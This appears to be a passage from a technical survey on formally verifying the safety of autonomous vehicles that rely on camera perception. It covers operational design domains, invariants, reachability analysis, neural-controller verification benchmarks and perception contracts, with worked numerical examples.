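The *operational design domain* (ODD) of a driving system is the set of conditions it is designed for. The definition by the standards body SAE International, quoted in *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization* (2024), includes weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road features. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats the ODD as a subset of everything the vehicle could encounter, defined by statements about attributes from a standard list such as ISO 34503. In the notation used here, E is everything the vehicle could encounter and E₀ is the ODD. A statement such as "rain below 10 mm/h and the sun above the horizon" selects the members of E₀.

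The match is imperfect because e affects only the sensor data. A wet road changes the image but also makes the car skid further, so it has to appear in the dynamics or the disturbance too. A speed limit restricts the state. An ODD written by engineers therefore usually becomes limits on several parts of the model.

Hsieh and colleagues also suggest searching for the conditions under which the claim holds and declaring those to be the ODD. Such a set may have an awkward shape, judging by the experiments of Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*. They added fog, darkness, rain and snow to 7,481 road photographs in 4,201 combinations of type and strength, then ran three vehicle detectors on the altered images. They counted a combination as acceptable if the detector's F1 score, which penalizes both missed vehicles and false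 alarms, was at least 0.65.

| Detector | F1 in clear conditions | Acceptable combinations | F1 in medium fog and full darkness setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 3,007 | 0.643 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 2,266 | 0.663 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 489 | 0.667 |

The detector with the best score in clear conditions was the only one to fail in that mixture of fog and darkness. When Li and colleagues used one detector's boundary to predict another's results, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with under 1% when they used the detector's own boundary. So separate limits on fog and darkness may not describe which combinations of the two a network can handle, and replacing the network may change E₀. But these scores are for individual images, and an acceptable score doesn't make the closed loop safe.

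It is also hard to describe conditions with numbers that apply outside the experiment. The fog in Li and colleagues' images has a physical scale, since at full strength it lets through 5% of the light from an object 50 metres away. Simulators often use percentage settings instead. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), fog density and the height of the sun were the weather settings with the most effect on detection, but a fog density in per cent has to be calibrated before it can describe a real road.

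Even a rain intensity given in millimetres per hour can leave the conditions unclear. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, report measurements from an outdoor rain simulator at the CARISSMA test site, where nominal settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. Drop size matters too. In one experiment they describe, a laser range sensor detected fewer points on its target as the rain grew heavier, then more again at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed this to changes in the nozzles, drop sizes and spray pattern.

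Some conditions are missing from E₀ because nobody thinks of them. In the cone scenario, Ghosh and colleagues found that the network performed poorly when a broken-down car beside the cones was nearly the same colour as the cones. An ODD is unlikely to mention the colour of broken-down cars.

### Claims that miss their purpose

An initial set can contain states from which no controller could keep the system safe. In the taxiing benchmark, the initial set extends to the edge of the runway, and an aircraft that starts there pointing outwards leaves the runway in one step, before any steering takes effect. In the braking benchmark, full braking slows the car at 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s, but the initial set includes that speed at every distance down to zero.

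Under this braking limit, roughly 3,300 of the 10,000 cells contain a start from which the car cannot brake in time. These cells make up all but about 150 of the 3,464 that fail, so the number of failures mostly reflects how large a box the benchmark's designers chose. This does little harm when the task is to identify which cells are safe, but a claim that the whole box is safe would be false for any perception system, even a perfect one. A sensible X₀ lies well inside the set of starts from which a car with perfect perception can stay safe.

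The farm robot in the 2021 preprint by Hsieh and colleagues has a mistake in the unsafe set itself. The robot drives at 1 m/s between two rows of crops. Hsieh and colleagues want to avoid two outcomes. If the robot is more than 0.228 metres off centre, it hits the corn. If it points more than 30° away from the row, the network becomes so inaccurate that recovery may be impossible. But the preprint defines the unsafe set as

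U = { |y| > 0.228 and |θ| > 30° }.

With "and", a state is unsafe only if the robot is both too far off centre and too far from parallel to the row. A robot half a metre off centre but parallel to the row would count as safe, even though it has driven into the corn. So would a robot in the middle of the row that has turned sideways. The stated aims therefore need "or". The mistake is easy to make because the safe set does need "and", since the robot must be close enough to the centre and straight enough. The unsafe set is the opposite of that condition, which turns the "and" into "or".

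In the 2022 journal version, Hsieh and colleagues raise the distance limit to 0.38 metres, half the width of the row, but keep the "and". The mistake does not appear to have affected their calculations, which cover states within 0.228 metres and 30° and use a separate error function instead of U. A verification tool that used the printed formula as its specification could approve a robot that drives over the crop.

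The new distance limit partly solves another problem. In the preprint, the region under analysis extended to the distance at which the robot hits the corn. The 2022 version leaves a 15 cm margin, which is still too small for some states. The robot can turn by at most 0.5 radians per second, so if it is 0.228 metres off centre and points 30° outwards, it drifts another 28 cm before it is parallel to the row. At 0.228 metres off centre, no controller can keep the robot from hitting the corn if it points outwards by more than about 22°.

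The lane-keeping car's unsafe set has no heading limit, so a car 1.9 metres from the centre and at right angles to the road is formally safe. With unlimited time this usually does no harm, because such a car soon leaves the lane and violates the claim anyway, but with a finite horizon the car may be in that position at the last step without having violated the claim. A car that has turned round and follows the lane centre in the wrong direction never violates the claim, even with unlimited time.

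E₀ can be empty by mistake. If one part of an ODD permits only night driving and another requires the sun to be above the horizon, no environment meets both conditions. The claim is then true of every system because there is nothing to check. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates ODDs from a common text format into logical formulas, so that a solver can look for such contradictions.

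A solver gives no warning when E₀ is very small. For the lane-keeping car, E₀ contains six combinations of road and light, none with rain, night or bends. In the greyscale braking benchmark, four numbers between −0.01 and 0.01 control the variation in the artificial camera images. These numbers have no direct physical meaning, so it is unclear which lighting or weather "every environment" covers.

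Trying the formulas on a few states with an obvious answer, such as a robot standing in the corn, catches many of these mistakes before anyone starts a proof. A complete claim specifies:

- the state variables, with their units and signs, and the point on the vehicle whose position they give
- the initial set, which must not overlap the unsafe set or contain hopeless starts
- the permitted environments, in measurable quantities, and whether they can change during a run
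- any disturbances to the motion, such as wind or skidding
- the unsafe set, with every "and" and "or" checked
- the length of a step and the number of steps, with a reason if the number is finite
- the goal and its deadline, if there is one
- whether the claim covers every start and environment or a random one, and in the second case the distribution.

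## Checking the loop when perception error has a known bound

Suppose the percept equals x + v, where x is the true value and v is an error with |v| ≤ b. The loop can then be described without the image or the network. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) write it this way in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, because a safety proof then needs only a bound on v and no model of the camera. Engineers can derive b from the safety claim or estimate it from test images, but here it is given. A single b for all conditions describes a network only crudely. Mitra and colleagues report that it works in fairly stationary environments but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary more.

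One equation is enough to show how the main methods work. Let x be a car's distance from the lane centre, positive to the left. At each step the controller moves the car back by a fraction k of the distance it perceives, and wind pushes the car by up to c:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k(x(t) + v(t)) + w(t), with |v(t)| ≤ b, |w(t)| ≤ c and 0 < k ≤ 1

In the numerical example, k = 0.2, b = 0.5 m and c = 0.1 m. The car starts within 1.2 m of the centre, and any position more than 2.0 m from it is unsafe. The errors and pushes may vary in any way from step to step, so a constant bias is allowed.

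### Sets the car never leaves

An *inductive invariant* is a set of states that meets three conditions:

- It contains the initial set.
- It lies inside the safe set.
- It is closed under one step: from any state in it, with any permitted error and disturbance, the next state is also in it.

Such a set proves that the car stays safe for unlimited time, and the only calculation in the proof concerns a single step. The first condition means the car starts in the set. The third ensures that a car in the set is still there after the next step, so it never leaves. The second ensures that every state in the set is safe.

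For the car, the natural candidates are intervals |x| ≤ r. Collecting the two x terms gives

x(t+1) = (1 − k) x(t) − k v(t) + w(t).

From inside the interval, the largest possible next value is (1 − k) r + k b + c, which occurs at x = r, v = −b and w = c. The smallest is its mirror image. The interval is therefore closed exactly when

(1 − k) r + k b + c ≤ r, which simplifies to r ≥ b + c/k.

If r is any smaller, a car at x = r with the worst error and the worst push leaves the interval in one step. With the numbers above, b + c/k = 0.5 + 0.1/0.2 = 1.0 m. Any r from 1.2 m to 2.0 m meets all three conditions, so the car is safe forever.

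The same formula gives the largest error the car can tolerate. Setting r to the 2.0 m limit gives b ≤ 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 m, three times the assumed error. If b were 1.6 m, a car that starts at 1.2 m could cross the limit in ten steps under the worst errors and pushes.

Steering harder reduces the effect of the wind but not of the perception error. With k = 1 the smallest closed interval shrinks from 1.0 m to 0.6 m, and no choice of k brings it below b. Beyond k = 1 the car overshoots the centre and the formula changes. At k = 1.8 the interval grows to 5 m. For the lane-keeping car described earlier, k is about 0.045 near the centre. If the heading estimate is exact, a 30 cm distance error and 1 cm pushes give an interval of 30 + 22 = 52 cm.

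Invariants are harder to find when the state has several variables. The safe set itself usually fails the third condition. For example, the lane-keeping car that is sideways and 1.9 m from the centre is in the safe set, but it leaves the lane in the next step. An invariant for that car must also limit its heading, and the permitted headings depend on its distance from the centre.

Engineers therefore often search for a function whose values define the set. A *barrier function* B is at most zero on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set, and if B is at most zero at one state, it is at most zero at every possible next state. The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant. For the car, B(x) = x² − 1.44 works, because B(x) ≤ 0 exactly when |x| ≤ 1.2.

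A *Lyapunov function* is a non-negative quantity, similar to energy, that falls at every step outside some region around the target. For the car, V(x) = |x| satisfies V(x(t+1)) ≤ 0.8 V(x(t)) + 0.2, so V falls whenever it is above 1.0. Every interval with r ≥ 1.0 is therefore closed, and the car also approaches the 1.0 m band from any starting position. A barrier function is a weaker requirement because it does not guarantee this approach.

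The usual way to find either kind of function is to choose a general form, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients or a small neural network, and have a program search for parameter values that satisfy the conditions at every state. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues note in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) that such functions give formal guarantees but are often difficult to compute.

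In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) describe "measurement-robust" barrier functions, which require each action to be safe for every state consistent with the percept. They note that such a function may not exist if the error bound is large. In the car example, a percept of 0 is consistent with the car being b to the left of the centre or b to the right, and a single action has to be safe in both cases. Any action that moves the car inwards from one position moves it outwards from the other, so b + c must not exceed 2.0 m. If b exceeds 1.9 m, no controller that uses only the current percept can make the 2.0 m band closed.

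### Following the reachable states forward and backward

*Reachability analysis* starts from the initial set, computes all states the system can occupy after each step, and checks each of these reachable sets against the unsafe set, so no one has to guess a set. For the car, a set of radius r leads to one of radius 0.8 r + 0.2, so the radii are 1.2, 1.16, 1.128 and so on, approaching 1.0.

The computation can also run backward from the unsafe set, by finding the states from which the car may become unsafe in one step, then in two, and so on. The system is safe if these states never include a permitted start. With b = 0.5 m, a car can be past 2.0 m after the next step only if 0.8|x| + 0.2 > 2.0, which means |x| > 2.25 m. Such a car is already unsafe, so the backward set does not grow, and a car that starts within 2.0 m always stays within it. With b = 1.6 m, the backward set spreads inwards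 until it reaches the permitted starts.

| Steps | Forward radius, b = 0.5 m | Forward radius, b = 1.6 m | Inner edge of the backward set, b = 1.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.200 | 1.200 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 1.160 | 1.380 | 1.975 |
| 2 | 1.128 | 1.524 | 1.944 |
| 3 | 1.102 | 1.639 | 1.905 |
| 5 | 1.066 | 1.805 | 1.795 |
| 10 | 1.021 | 2.003 | 1.169 |

The forward and backward computations both show the danger at ten steps, when the forward radius passes 2.0 m and the backward set passes 1.2 m. One can also combine them by running each for five steps. After five forward steps the car may be up to 1.805 m out, and from anywhere beyond 1.795 m it may become unsafe within five more.

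Computing the reachable sets for ten steps normally proves safety for those ten steps only. But if a reachable set fits inside an earlier one, the sets from the earlier one onwards together form an inductive invariant. With b = 0.5 m this happens at the first step, because the radius shrinks from 1.2 to 1.16. It never happens if the car starts at the centre, because the radii then grow from 0 to 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and so on towards 1.0. In that case a step-by-step computation could run forever without proving safety for unlimited time, although the invariant |x| ≤ 1.0 proves it directly.

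Proving that the car reaches a goal requires a different backward set, because with errors and disturbances a state that *may* reach a target need not do so. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish states that may reach the target from states that must. For the target |x| ≤ 1.1, the car is certain to be in it after one step if it starts within 1.125 m of the centre, and may be in it if it starts within 1.625 m. A proof that the car avoids an unsafe set has to cover every state that may enter the set, and including extra states is harmless. Extra states would invalidate a proof that the car reaches a goal, so that proof can include only states that must reach it.

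### Why the computed sets grow too large

For the car, each reachable set is an interval that we can compute exactly by hand. With several variables, nonlinear dynamics and a neural network in the controller, the exact set is usually hard to describe. Tools instead compute an *over-approximation*, which is a simpler shape, such as a box, that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If the box doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the real system can't be in an unsafe state. But each step starts from the whole previous box, including states that no real execution reaches, so these extra states can accumulate.

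Some of the excess comes from ignoring that two quantities depend on each other. Suppose a tool bounds the car's position and its steering correction separately. The position is at most 1.2 m, and the correction may go the wrong way by up to 0.2 × (1.2 + 0.5) = 0.34 m. Adding the wind gives a bound of 1.64 m after one step and 2.168 m after two. This worst case combines a car far to the left with a correction that only a car far to the right would receive. The tool can no longer rule out an unsafe state, although the real car never goes beyond 1.2 m. Tools that analyse a neural controller and the dynamics in separate stages tend to overestimate the bound in this way.

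Rotation causes another kind of excess, the *wrapping effect*. If the system turns a square set of states with sides of 1 m by 45° at every step, the smallest upright box around the set after one step is 1.41 m wide. If the tool then turns that whole box, the next one is 2 m wide. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the box is 16 m wide.

*Splitting* the initial set gives a tighter bound. If the tool cuts the square into 100 smaller squares and follows each separately, the boxes together are only 2.5 m wide after eight steps. Splitting also takes more computation, which rises steeply with the number of variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten gives 100 pieces for two variables and a million for six.

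In *multi-step* or *symbolic* analysis, the tool treats several steps as one calculation and so keeps track of how the later states depend on the first. For the car, two steps together give

x(2) = 0.64 x(0) − 0.16 v(0) − 0.2 v(1) + 0.8 w(0) + w(1),

which is at most 1.128 m, the exact radius. For the turning square, bounding all eight steps together returns the original square. The Taylor models that Geng and colleagues use also preserve such relationships. Each one is a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that contains the remaining error. Multi-step formulas grow with every step they cover, so tools tend to apply them to short stretches or only where the cheaper analysis fails.

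If an enclosure touches the unsafe set, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unsafe or the enclosure may be too large. Proving that the system is unsafe requires an actual execution that enters the unsafe set.

Better software cannot remove every inconclusive result. In *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) studied models that combine switching between modes with continuously changing variables. A simple kind, the timed automaton, has only clocks that run at the same rate, and an algorithm can always determine which states the automaton can reach. They proved that adding one stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes finding the reachable states undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it correctly for every such model.

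The proof in Mitra's lecture slides, *Reachability analysis*, uses two-counter machines, which are very simple computers that store two whole numbers yet can run any program. Each machine can be encoded as a model that reaches a marked state exactly when the program halts, so a perfect reachability checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The theorem applies to whole classes of models over unlimited time. It is still possible to prove that a particular car is safe, as the invariant above does.

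### Perception error as an opponent

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* treats the check as a game against an opponent who knows the true state. At every moment, the opponent picks the perception error and the disturbance, within their bounds, to try to push the system into the unsafe set. If the opponent cannot succeed, no sequence of errors and disturbances within those bounds can make the system unsafe.

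The method computes a *value function* V from a margin l(x), which is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. For the car, l(x) = 2.0 − |x|. The value V of a state is the smallest margin from then until the end of the horizon if the opponent plays perfectly. A start at 1.2 m with b = 0.5 m has a value of 0.8 m, because the margin is smallest at the start. For a start at the centre, the value approaches 1.0 m as the horizon grows. The states with V ≤ 0 are the backward reachable set.

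The calculation runs backward in time. At the final moment, V equals l. One step earlier, V is the smaller of the state's own margin and the worst value among its possible next states. In continuous time this rule becomes a differential equation, which a computer solves on a grid of states. At each grid point the solver needs the quantity

min over v and w of ∇V(x) · f(x, g(x + v), w),

where f now gives the rate of change of the state. This is the fastest rate at which the opponent can reduce the value.

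In the usual version of the method, the controller chooses its best action from the true state, which it cannot do if perception is wrong. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the controller in advance, so that only the error and the disturbance remain free. If the controller is simple, they compute the minimum exactly. If it is a neural network, they use the network verifier α,β-CROWN to bound its output over all percepts within the error bound, then take the worst action in that range. The result is still sound, but it may be pessimistic, because the range may include actions that no permitted error would produce.

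Lin and colleagues' first case study is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s that must stay within 10 m of the centre line for 20 seconds. The steering command depends on a weighted sum of the perceived offset and heading. It moves in only one direction as either error increases, so the worst error is always at one end of its range. They measured the network's errors on simulated runway images, then chose bounds wide enough to cover a given share of them. An aircraft that started on the centre line and pointed along it was provably safe with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. Each check took at most two seconds on a graphics processor.

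That figure is not a probability of safe taxiing, because the proof covers only runs in which every error stays within the bounds. About one error in 310 lay outside them, so a 20-second run at twenty images a second would contain about one such error on average. At a slightly higher coverage of 99.7%, the original controller was no longer safe, but controllers with other weights were. Giving the offset too much weight made the aircraft over-correct, and giving the heading too much let it drift off course while its percepts showed it aligned with the centre line.

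The second case study is a lunar rover that drives at 1 m/s among obstacles. In the dark, its position error can grow by 10 cm per second in each direction and its heading error by about 1.1° per second. Turning on the headlights resets both errors to zero but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues checked a controller stored as a table and a neural network trained to imitate it. The set of states that might lead to a collision was consistently larger for the network, partly because it imitates the table imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its output are loose. They used the results to build a rule that switches on the headlights only when safety requires it.

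They also searched for the table controller's unsafe states by random simulation, with 10,000 runs from every grid state and errors drawn uniformly from the permitted range. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation found. The car example suggests why. If the car's errors and pushes are uniform and independent at every step, its position has a standard deviation of 14 cm around the centre. The worst case of 1.0 m is more than seven standard deviations away, so random runs will almost never reach it.

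In a simplified test with one obstacle and a fixed error bound, Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets. NNV's region of possible collisions was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. They attribute the rising ratio to the wrapping effect, but much of the rise may come from counting the obstacle itself. Both regions should include the obstacle, whose dimensions give it a volume of 19.7 units, out of 27.4 in their own half-second result. Without the obstacle, NNV's region is about four times as large at every horizon, with no clear trend. NNV is still much less precise in this test, at least in the setting they used, which replaces each set with a box at every step.

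The grid limits Hamilton–Jacobi reachability because its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The taxiing study needed about a million grid points for three state variables. At 100 points per variable, a quadrotor with twelve state variables would need 10²⁴ points. The computed values are also approximate between grid points, so a starting state very close to the boundary of the safe region may be misclassified.

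### What tools for neural controllers can verify

Much of the current software handles a related problem, in which the controller g is a neural network that reads the exact state, so the percept equals x. To include a bounded error, a user would have to give the controller the whole box of percepts around x, which makes the enclosures larger.

An annual friendly competition compares such tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed in the latest edition on twelve benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. The table gives the time each of three tools took to verify some of the harder and easier benchmarks.

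| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | Inconclusive | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | Not verified |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
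| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Inconclusive | No result | Inconclusive |

One tool can prove a system safe when another is inconclusive, as happened with the double pendulum and the quadrotor. Success often depended on splitting the initial set into smaller pieces. CROWN-Reach used 225 pieces for the double pendulum and 1,024 for the quadrotor. For the obstacle-avoiding robot, it needed 640 pieces with the standard controller but only 25 with a controller whose training had included sets of uncertain states. How a network is trained can therefore affect the difficulty of verifying it as much as its size does.

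Two benchmarks remain open. In the docking problem, the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set it computed grew explosively. JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of starting speeds. In the other benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 control steps in which errors can build up. CORA verified it for an initial set 40% as wide as the original in each of four variables, or about 2.6% of the original volume.

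The networks in the competition are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, twelve inputs and nine outputs. The lane-detection network described earlier has 393,216 inputs. Sasaki and colleagues say that tools can analyse some much larger networks in isolation, and suggest that the closed loop may be difficult because the network and the state interact repeatedly.

The answer can also depend on how a tool models time. Three of the four tools verified a single pendulum whose controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and it found a violation in that model. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a discrete-time version of the same benchmark, in which the physics also advances in steps, and lists its specification as false. These results don't contradict each other, because they concern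 three different mathematical systems.

*Closing the Loop* introduces CLIPPER, a tool that represents the dynamics and the network in a single graph and bounds them together. It uses one-step analysis by default and multi-step analysis where one-step analysis fails. It can also split the set of states during a run, not only at the start. In the two benchmarks tested, with the number of pieces fixed at 96, splitting during the run as well made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller and took 15 to 25% more computing time.

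Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER solved ten of twelve discrete-time problems from the 2025 competition, and CORA, the next best tool, solved eight. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true specifications. The other four problems it solved have false specifications, and for these "solved" means only that CLIPPER computed the reachable sets. On the unicycle problem, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while two older tools that translate the whole problem into integer programming took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds. CORA took only 13 seconds, probably because it can represent tilted sets, while CLIPPER reports axis-aligned boxes, whose overestimation can accumulate from step to step (the wrapping effect).

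FaBRIC, the method by Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, computes most of the run forward and the last few steps backward, then checks that the sets are compatible in the middle. The backward part is difficult because it requires bounds on the network's output over the preceding states before those states have been computed. FaBRIC starts with the entire operating region, computes a box that contains all the preceding states, and repeats the calculation inside that box. In a spacecraft-like rotation problem with six variables, this repetition shrank the box about 200-fold.

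The combination saves time on some problems but not others. A forward run checks the goal and the unsafe set together, but FaBRIC needs a separate run for each. Counting both runs, FaBRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast as forward analysis on the unicycle, where it used 47 forward steps and three backward steps. On the rotation problem it took about twice as long as forward analysis. On an easy problem with a cart and a spring, it took around 17 to 26 seconds, while forward analysis took two or three.

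## Deriving how much perception error the system can tolerate

The checks so far assumed a known error bound b, but engineers rarely have a bound they can justify for every state and lighting condition. They can instead start from the safety claim, work out which percepts keep the system in the safe set given its controller and physics, and then test whether the network's percepts are among them.

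For example, when the car described by a single equation is at position x and receives percept z, its next position is x − 0.2z plus a push of up to 0.1 m in either direction. The car is therefore guaranteed to stay within 2.0 m of the centre at that step exactly when x − 0.2z is within 1.9 m of the centre.

| True position x | Percepts that keep the car within 2.0 m | Percept may be too low by | Percept may be too high by |
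|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −9.5 to 9.5 m | 9.5 m | 9.5 m |
| 1.2 m | −3.5 to 15.5 m | 4.7 m | 14.3 m |
| 2.0 m | 0.5 to 19.5 m | 1.5 m | 17.5 m |

The tolerable error depends on the car's position and the direction of the error. At the edge of the safe set, a percept more than 1.5 m too low can let the car leave the set, while one 17.5 m too high sends the car across the lane but still within the limit. The single bound of 1.5 m from the previous section is the smallest tolerable error in the table.

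### Replacing perception with a set

Hsieh and colleagues replace the camera and the network with a function M that gives a set of percepts instead of one. M is an *abstraction* of perception if it contains every percept the real system can produce:

h(s(x, e)) is in M(x, e) for every state x and environment e.

In the abstract system, the controller may receive any member of the set, so the next state can be any member of

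{ f(x, g(z)) : z in M(x, e) }.

The real percept is one of the permitted choices at every step, so every real execution is also an execution of the abstract system. The abstract system usually has many other executions, so M is an over-approximation.

Suppose I is an inductive invariant of the abstract system. If x(t) is in I, the real percept z = h(s(x(t), e)) is in M(x(t), e), because M is an abstraction. The abstract system could therefore also reach the next real state, f(x(t), g(z)), in one step, so that state is in I. This makes I an inductive invariant of the real system too, and the real system is safe. The argument needs M to contain the real percepts only for states in I, so we don't have to know how the network behaves once the car has left the road. In the 2022 journal version, Hsieh and colleagues let M depend on the state alone, so M(x) must contain the percepts for all conditions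 in E₀. The same argument then also covers light that changes during the run.

M is hard to choose because it must be large enough to contain the real percepts and small enough to preserve I. If M(x, e) contains every conceivable percept, the abstraction allows executions in which the car drives off the road. A set containing only the network's actual output is also an abstraction, but nobody can reason about it.

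### Building the set for the lane-keeping car

Hsieh and colleagues begin with a proof that the car is safe under perfect perception. They use the error function V = √(d² + ψ²), with d in metres and ψ in radians, and require that V never grows from one step to the next. V is at most 1.23 for the permitted starts, so a car that meets this requirement never gets more than 1.23 m from the centre, well short of the 2.0 m limit. They then construct M in five steps:

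1. They divide the range of permitted starts into 40, 80 or 160 cells. Each cell is 0.3 m wide and covers 6°, 3° or 1.5° of heading.
2. In each cell, they render images from random states and conditions, run the network on them, and use linear regression to fit the average percept as a function of the true one. This average, A z\* + b for a true percept z\*, becomes the centre of M and absorbs the network's typical bias in that cell.
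3. They search for the percept closest to the centre that would make V grow. The optimisation program Gurobi minimises ‖z − (A z\* + b)‖ over all states in the cell and all percepts z, subject to the condition that V is larger after the step than before it. M is a disc whose radius is just under this minimum.
4. They write M into the C code of the controller and the vehicle model, and check the whole with CBMC.
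5. They run the network on further images and count how often its percepts fall inside M.

Gurobi may stop slightly above the true minimum, so its reported error margin is subtracted from the radius. If no percept could make V grow, the radius is infinite. The check with CBMC matters because code can differ from the formula it implements. For example, the Stanley rule divides by the speed inside an arctangent, while the C code calls a library function that avoids the division. Computing all 160 discs took 18 minutes.

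One proposition in the paper is slightly stronger than the third step justifies. It states that the disc for one state contains no percept that would be harmful in any state of the same cell. But the optimisation compares each state only with percepts harmful in that state, so the disc is only guaranteed to exclude those. This weaker guarantee is enough for the safety proof.

The fifth step measures the share of real percepts that lie in M, called precision in the original paper and *conformance* in later ones. The images covered all six combinations of road and light in E₀, with at least 300 images per cell. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, 300 images give 90% confidence that the true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. A cell therefore has to score over 96% to show with that confidence that its true share exceeds 90%. This applies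 to one cell at a time, and 90% confidence about all 160 cells at once requires a margin of 11 points by the same inequality.

With 160 cells, several scored above 90%. Coarser divisions did worse because a straight line fits the network's average output less well over a larger range. The radius also has to suit the worst state in the cell, and a smaller cell may exclude that state. Testing only on two-lane roads also raised the scores, because the percepts scattered less and more of them fell within the same discs.

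The number of cells in a grid grows steeply with the number of variables, so Hsieh and colleagues also tried dividing the region into eight levels of V and four quadrants. The resulting maps had the same weak spots as those from the grid.

### Where the tolerance shrinks to nothing

The lowest scores were in the cells around the lane centre, where the car is safest. Many of these cells scored close to zero.

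The one-equation car has the same problem. If there is no wind and the car must never end a step further from the centre than it started, the percept must lie between 0 and 10x. When the car is 10 cm left of centre, any percept from 0 to 1 m is allowed, but when it is at the centre, only a percept of exactly 0 is allowed, so the radius of M there is zero.

Bias makes the problem worse. With the 30 cm bias from the earlier example, the average percept for a car 10 cm right of centre is 20 cm left of centre, so the car steers further right. The percept at the centre of M is then harmful. In such cases Hsieh and colleagues make M empty, which gives a conformance of zero by definition.

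The preprint contains good evidence that the requirement causes these gaps and the network does not. Hsieh and colleagues repeated the construction for the same network with three different error functions. The low scores moved each time to the states where the chosen function is zero:

| Error function that must not grow | Where the scores were low |
|---|---|
| Distance and heading combined, \|ψ + arctan(K d / v)\| | A diagonal band, where the two terms cancel |
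| Distance only, \|d\| | A band along the lane centre, at every heading |
| √(d² + ψ²) | A patch around the centred, straight position |

They consider the gap harmless because a car in those states is centred and aligned. That is true at that moment, but the proof excludes those cells. It therefore covers the approach to the centre line and not the driving along it, even though a lane-keeping car spends most of its time near the centre.

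In the 2022 version, Hsieh and colleagues also tried a looser requirement, that V stay below 1.27, which lets the car wander near the centre. The low-scoring cells around the centre disappeared. Low scores remained at two corners of the map, where the car is far from the centre and points outwards. From there, a bad percept can actually take the car out of its lane.

The results for the farm robot were almost the same, although it steers differently and uses a different network. It turns by running the wheels on its two sides at different speeds, and its network is a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition design. Hsieh and colleagues divided its states into 25, 100 or 400 cells and rendered images of five fields, with corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. The combined error function again produced a diagonal band of low scores. Scores were also low in the corners where the robot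 points towards the crop, and smaller cells scored higher.

### Learning the shape from counterexamples

A disc describes the tolerable errors poorly when the system can tolerate much larger errors in one direction than in another. In the first table, the largest disc centred on the true value at x = 2.0 m has a radius of 1.5 m, although errors of up to 17.5 m are acceptable in one direction. Astorga and colleagues therefore allow sets with more complicated shapes. Their *perception contract* is a condition on pairs of true and estimated percepts. If a pair satisfies the condition, then acting on the estimate from any state in the invariant with that true percept must lead to another state in the invariant.

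"Any state" includes variables that perception does not estimate, such as speed. In one of the paper's images, the network detected two lanes on a three-lane road, so the car held its course instead of steering right. This mistake breaks the invariant at higher speed but not at low speed. A contract that covers both speeds rejects the percept even if the car is driving slowly, which also makes contracts useful for monitoring a car on the road.

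The search for a contract alternates between two programs, a learner and Gurobi. From examples of acceptable and unacceptable pairs, the learner builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no conditions, that classifies every example correctly. Gurobi then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, that pair becomes a new unacceptable example and the learner starts again. The process ends when Gurobi finds no such pair, which took 141 rounds for the hardest region.

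For the lane-keeping car, the examples came from 24,144 simulated images, divided among 40 regions of position and heading. The invariant allowed V to rise as long as V stayed below a threshold ρ. The tree's conditions used either the two errors or all four true and estimated values. The table separates "clean" regions, where every training percept preserved the invariant, from regions where some did not.

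| System | Threshold ρ | Inputs to the tree | Contracts found, clean regions | Contracts found, other regions | Average time per clean region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 2.8 m/s | 0 | Errors | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 | 577 s |
| Car at 2.8 m/s | 0 | All four | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 | 1,035 s |
| Car at 2.8 m/s | 1.0 | Errors | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 72 s |
| Car at 2.8 m/s | 1.0 | All four | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 97 s |
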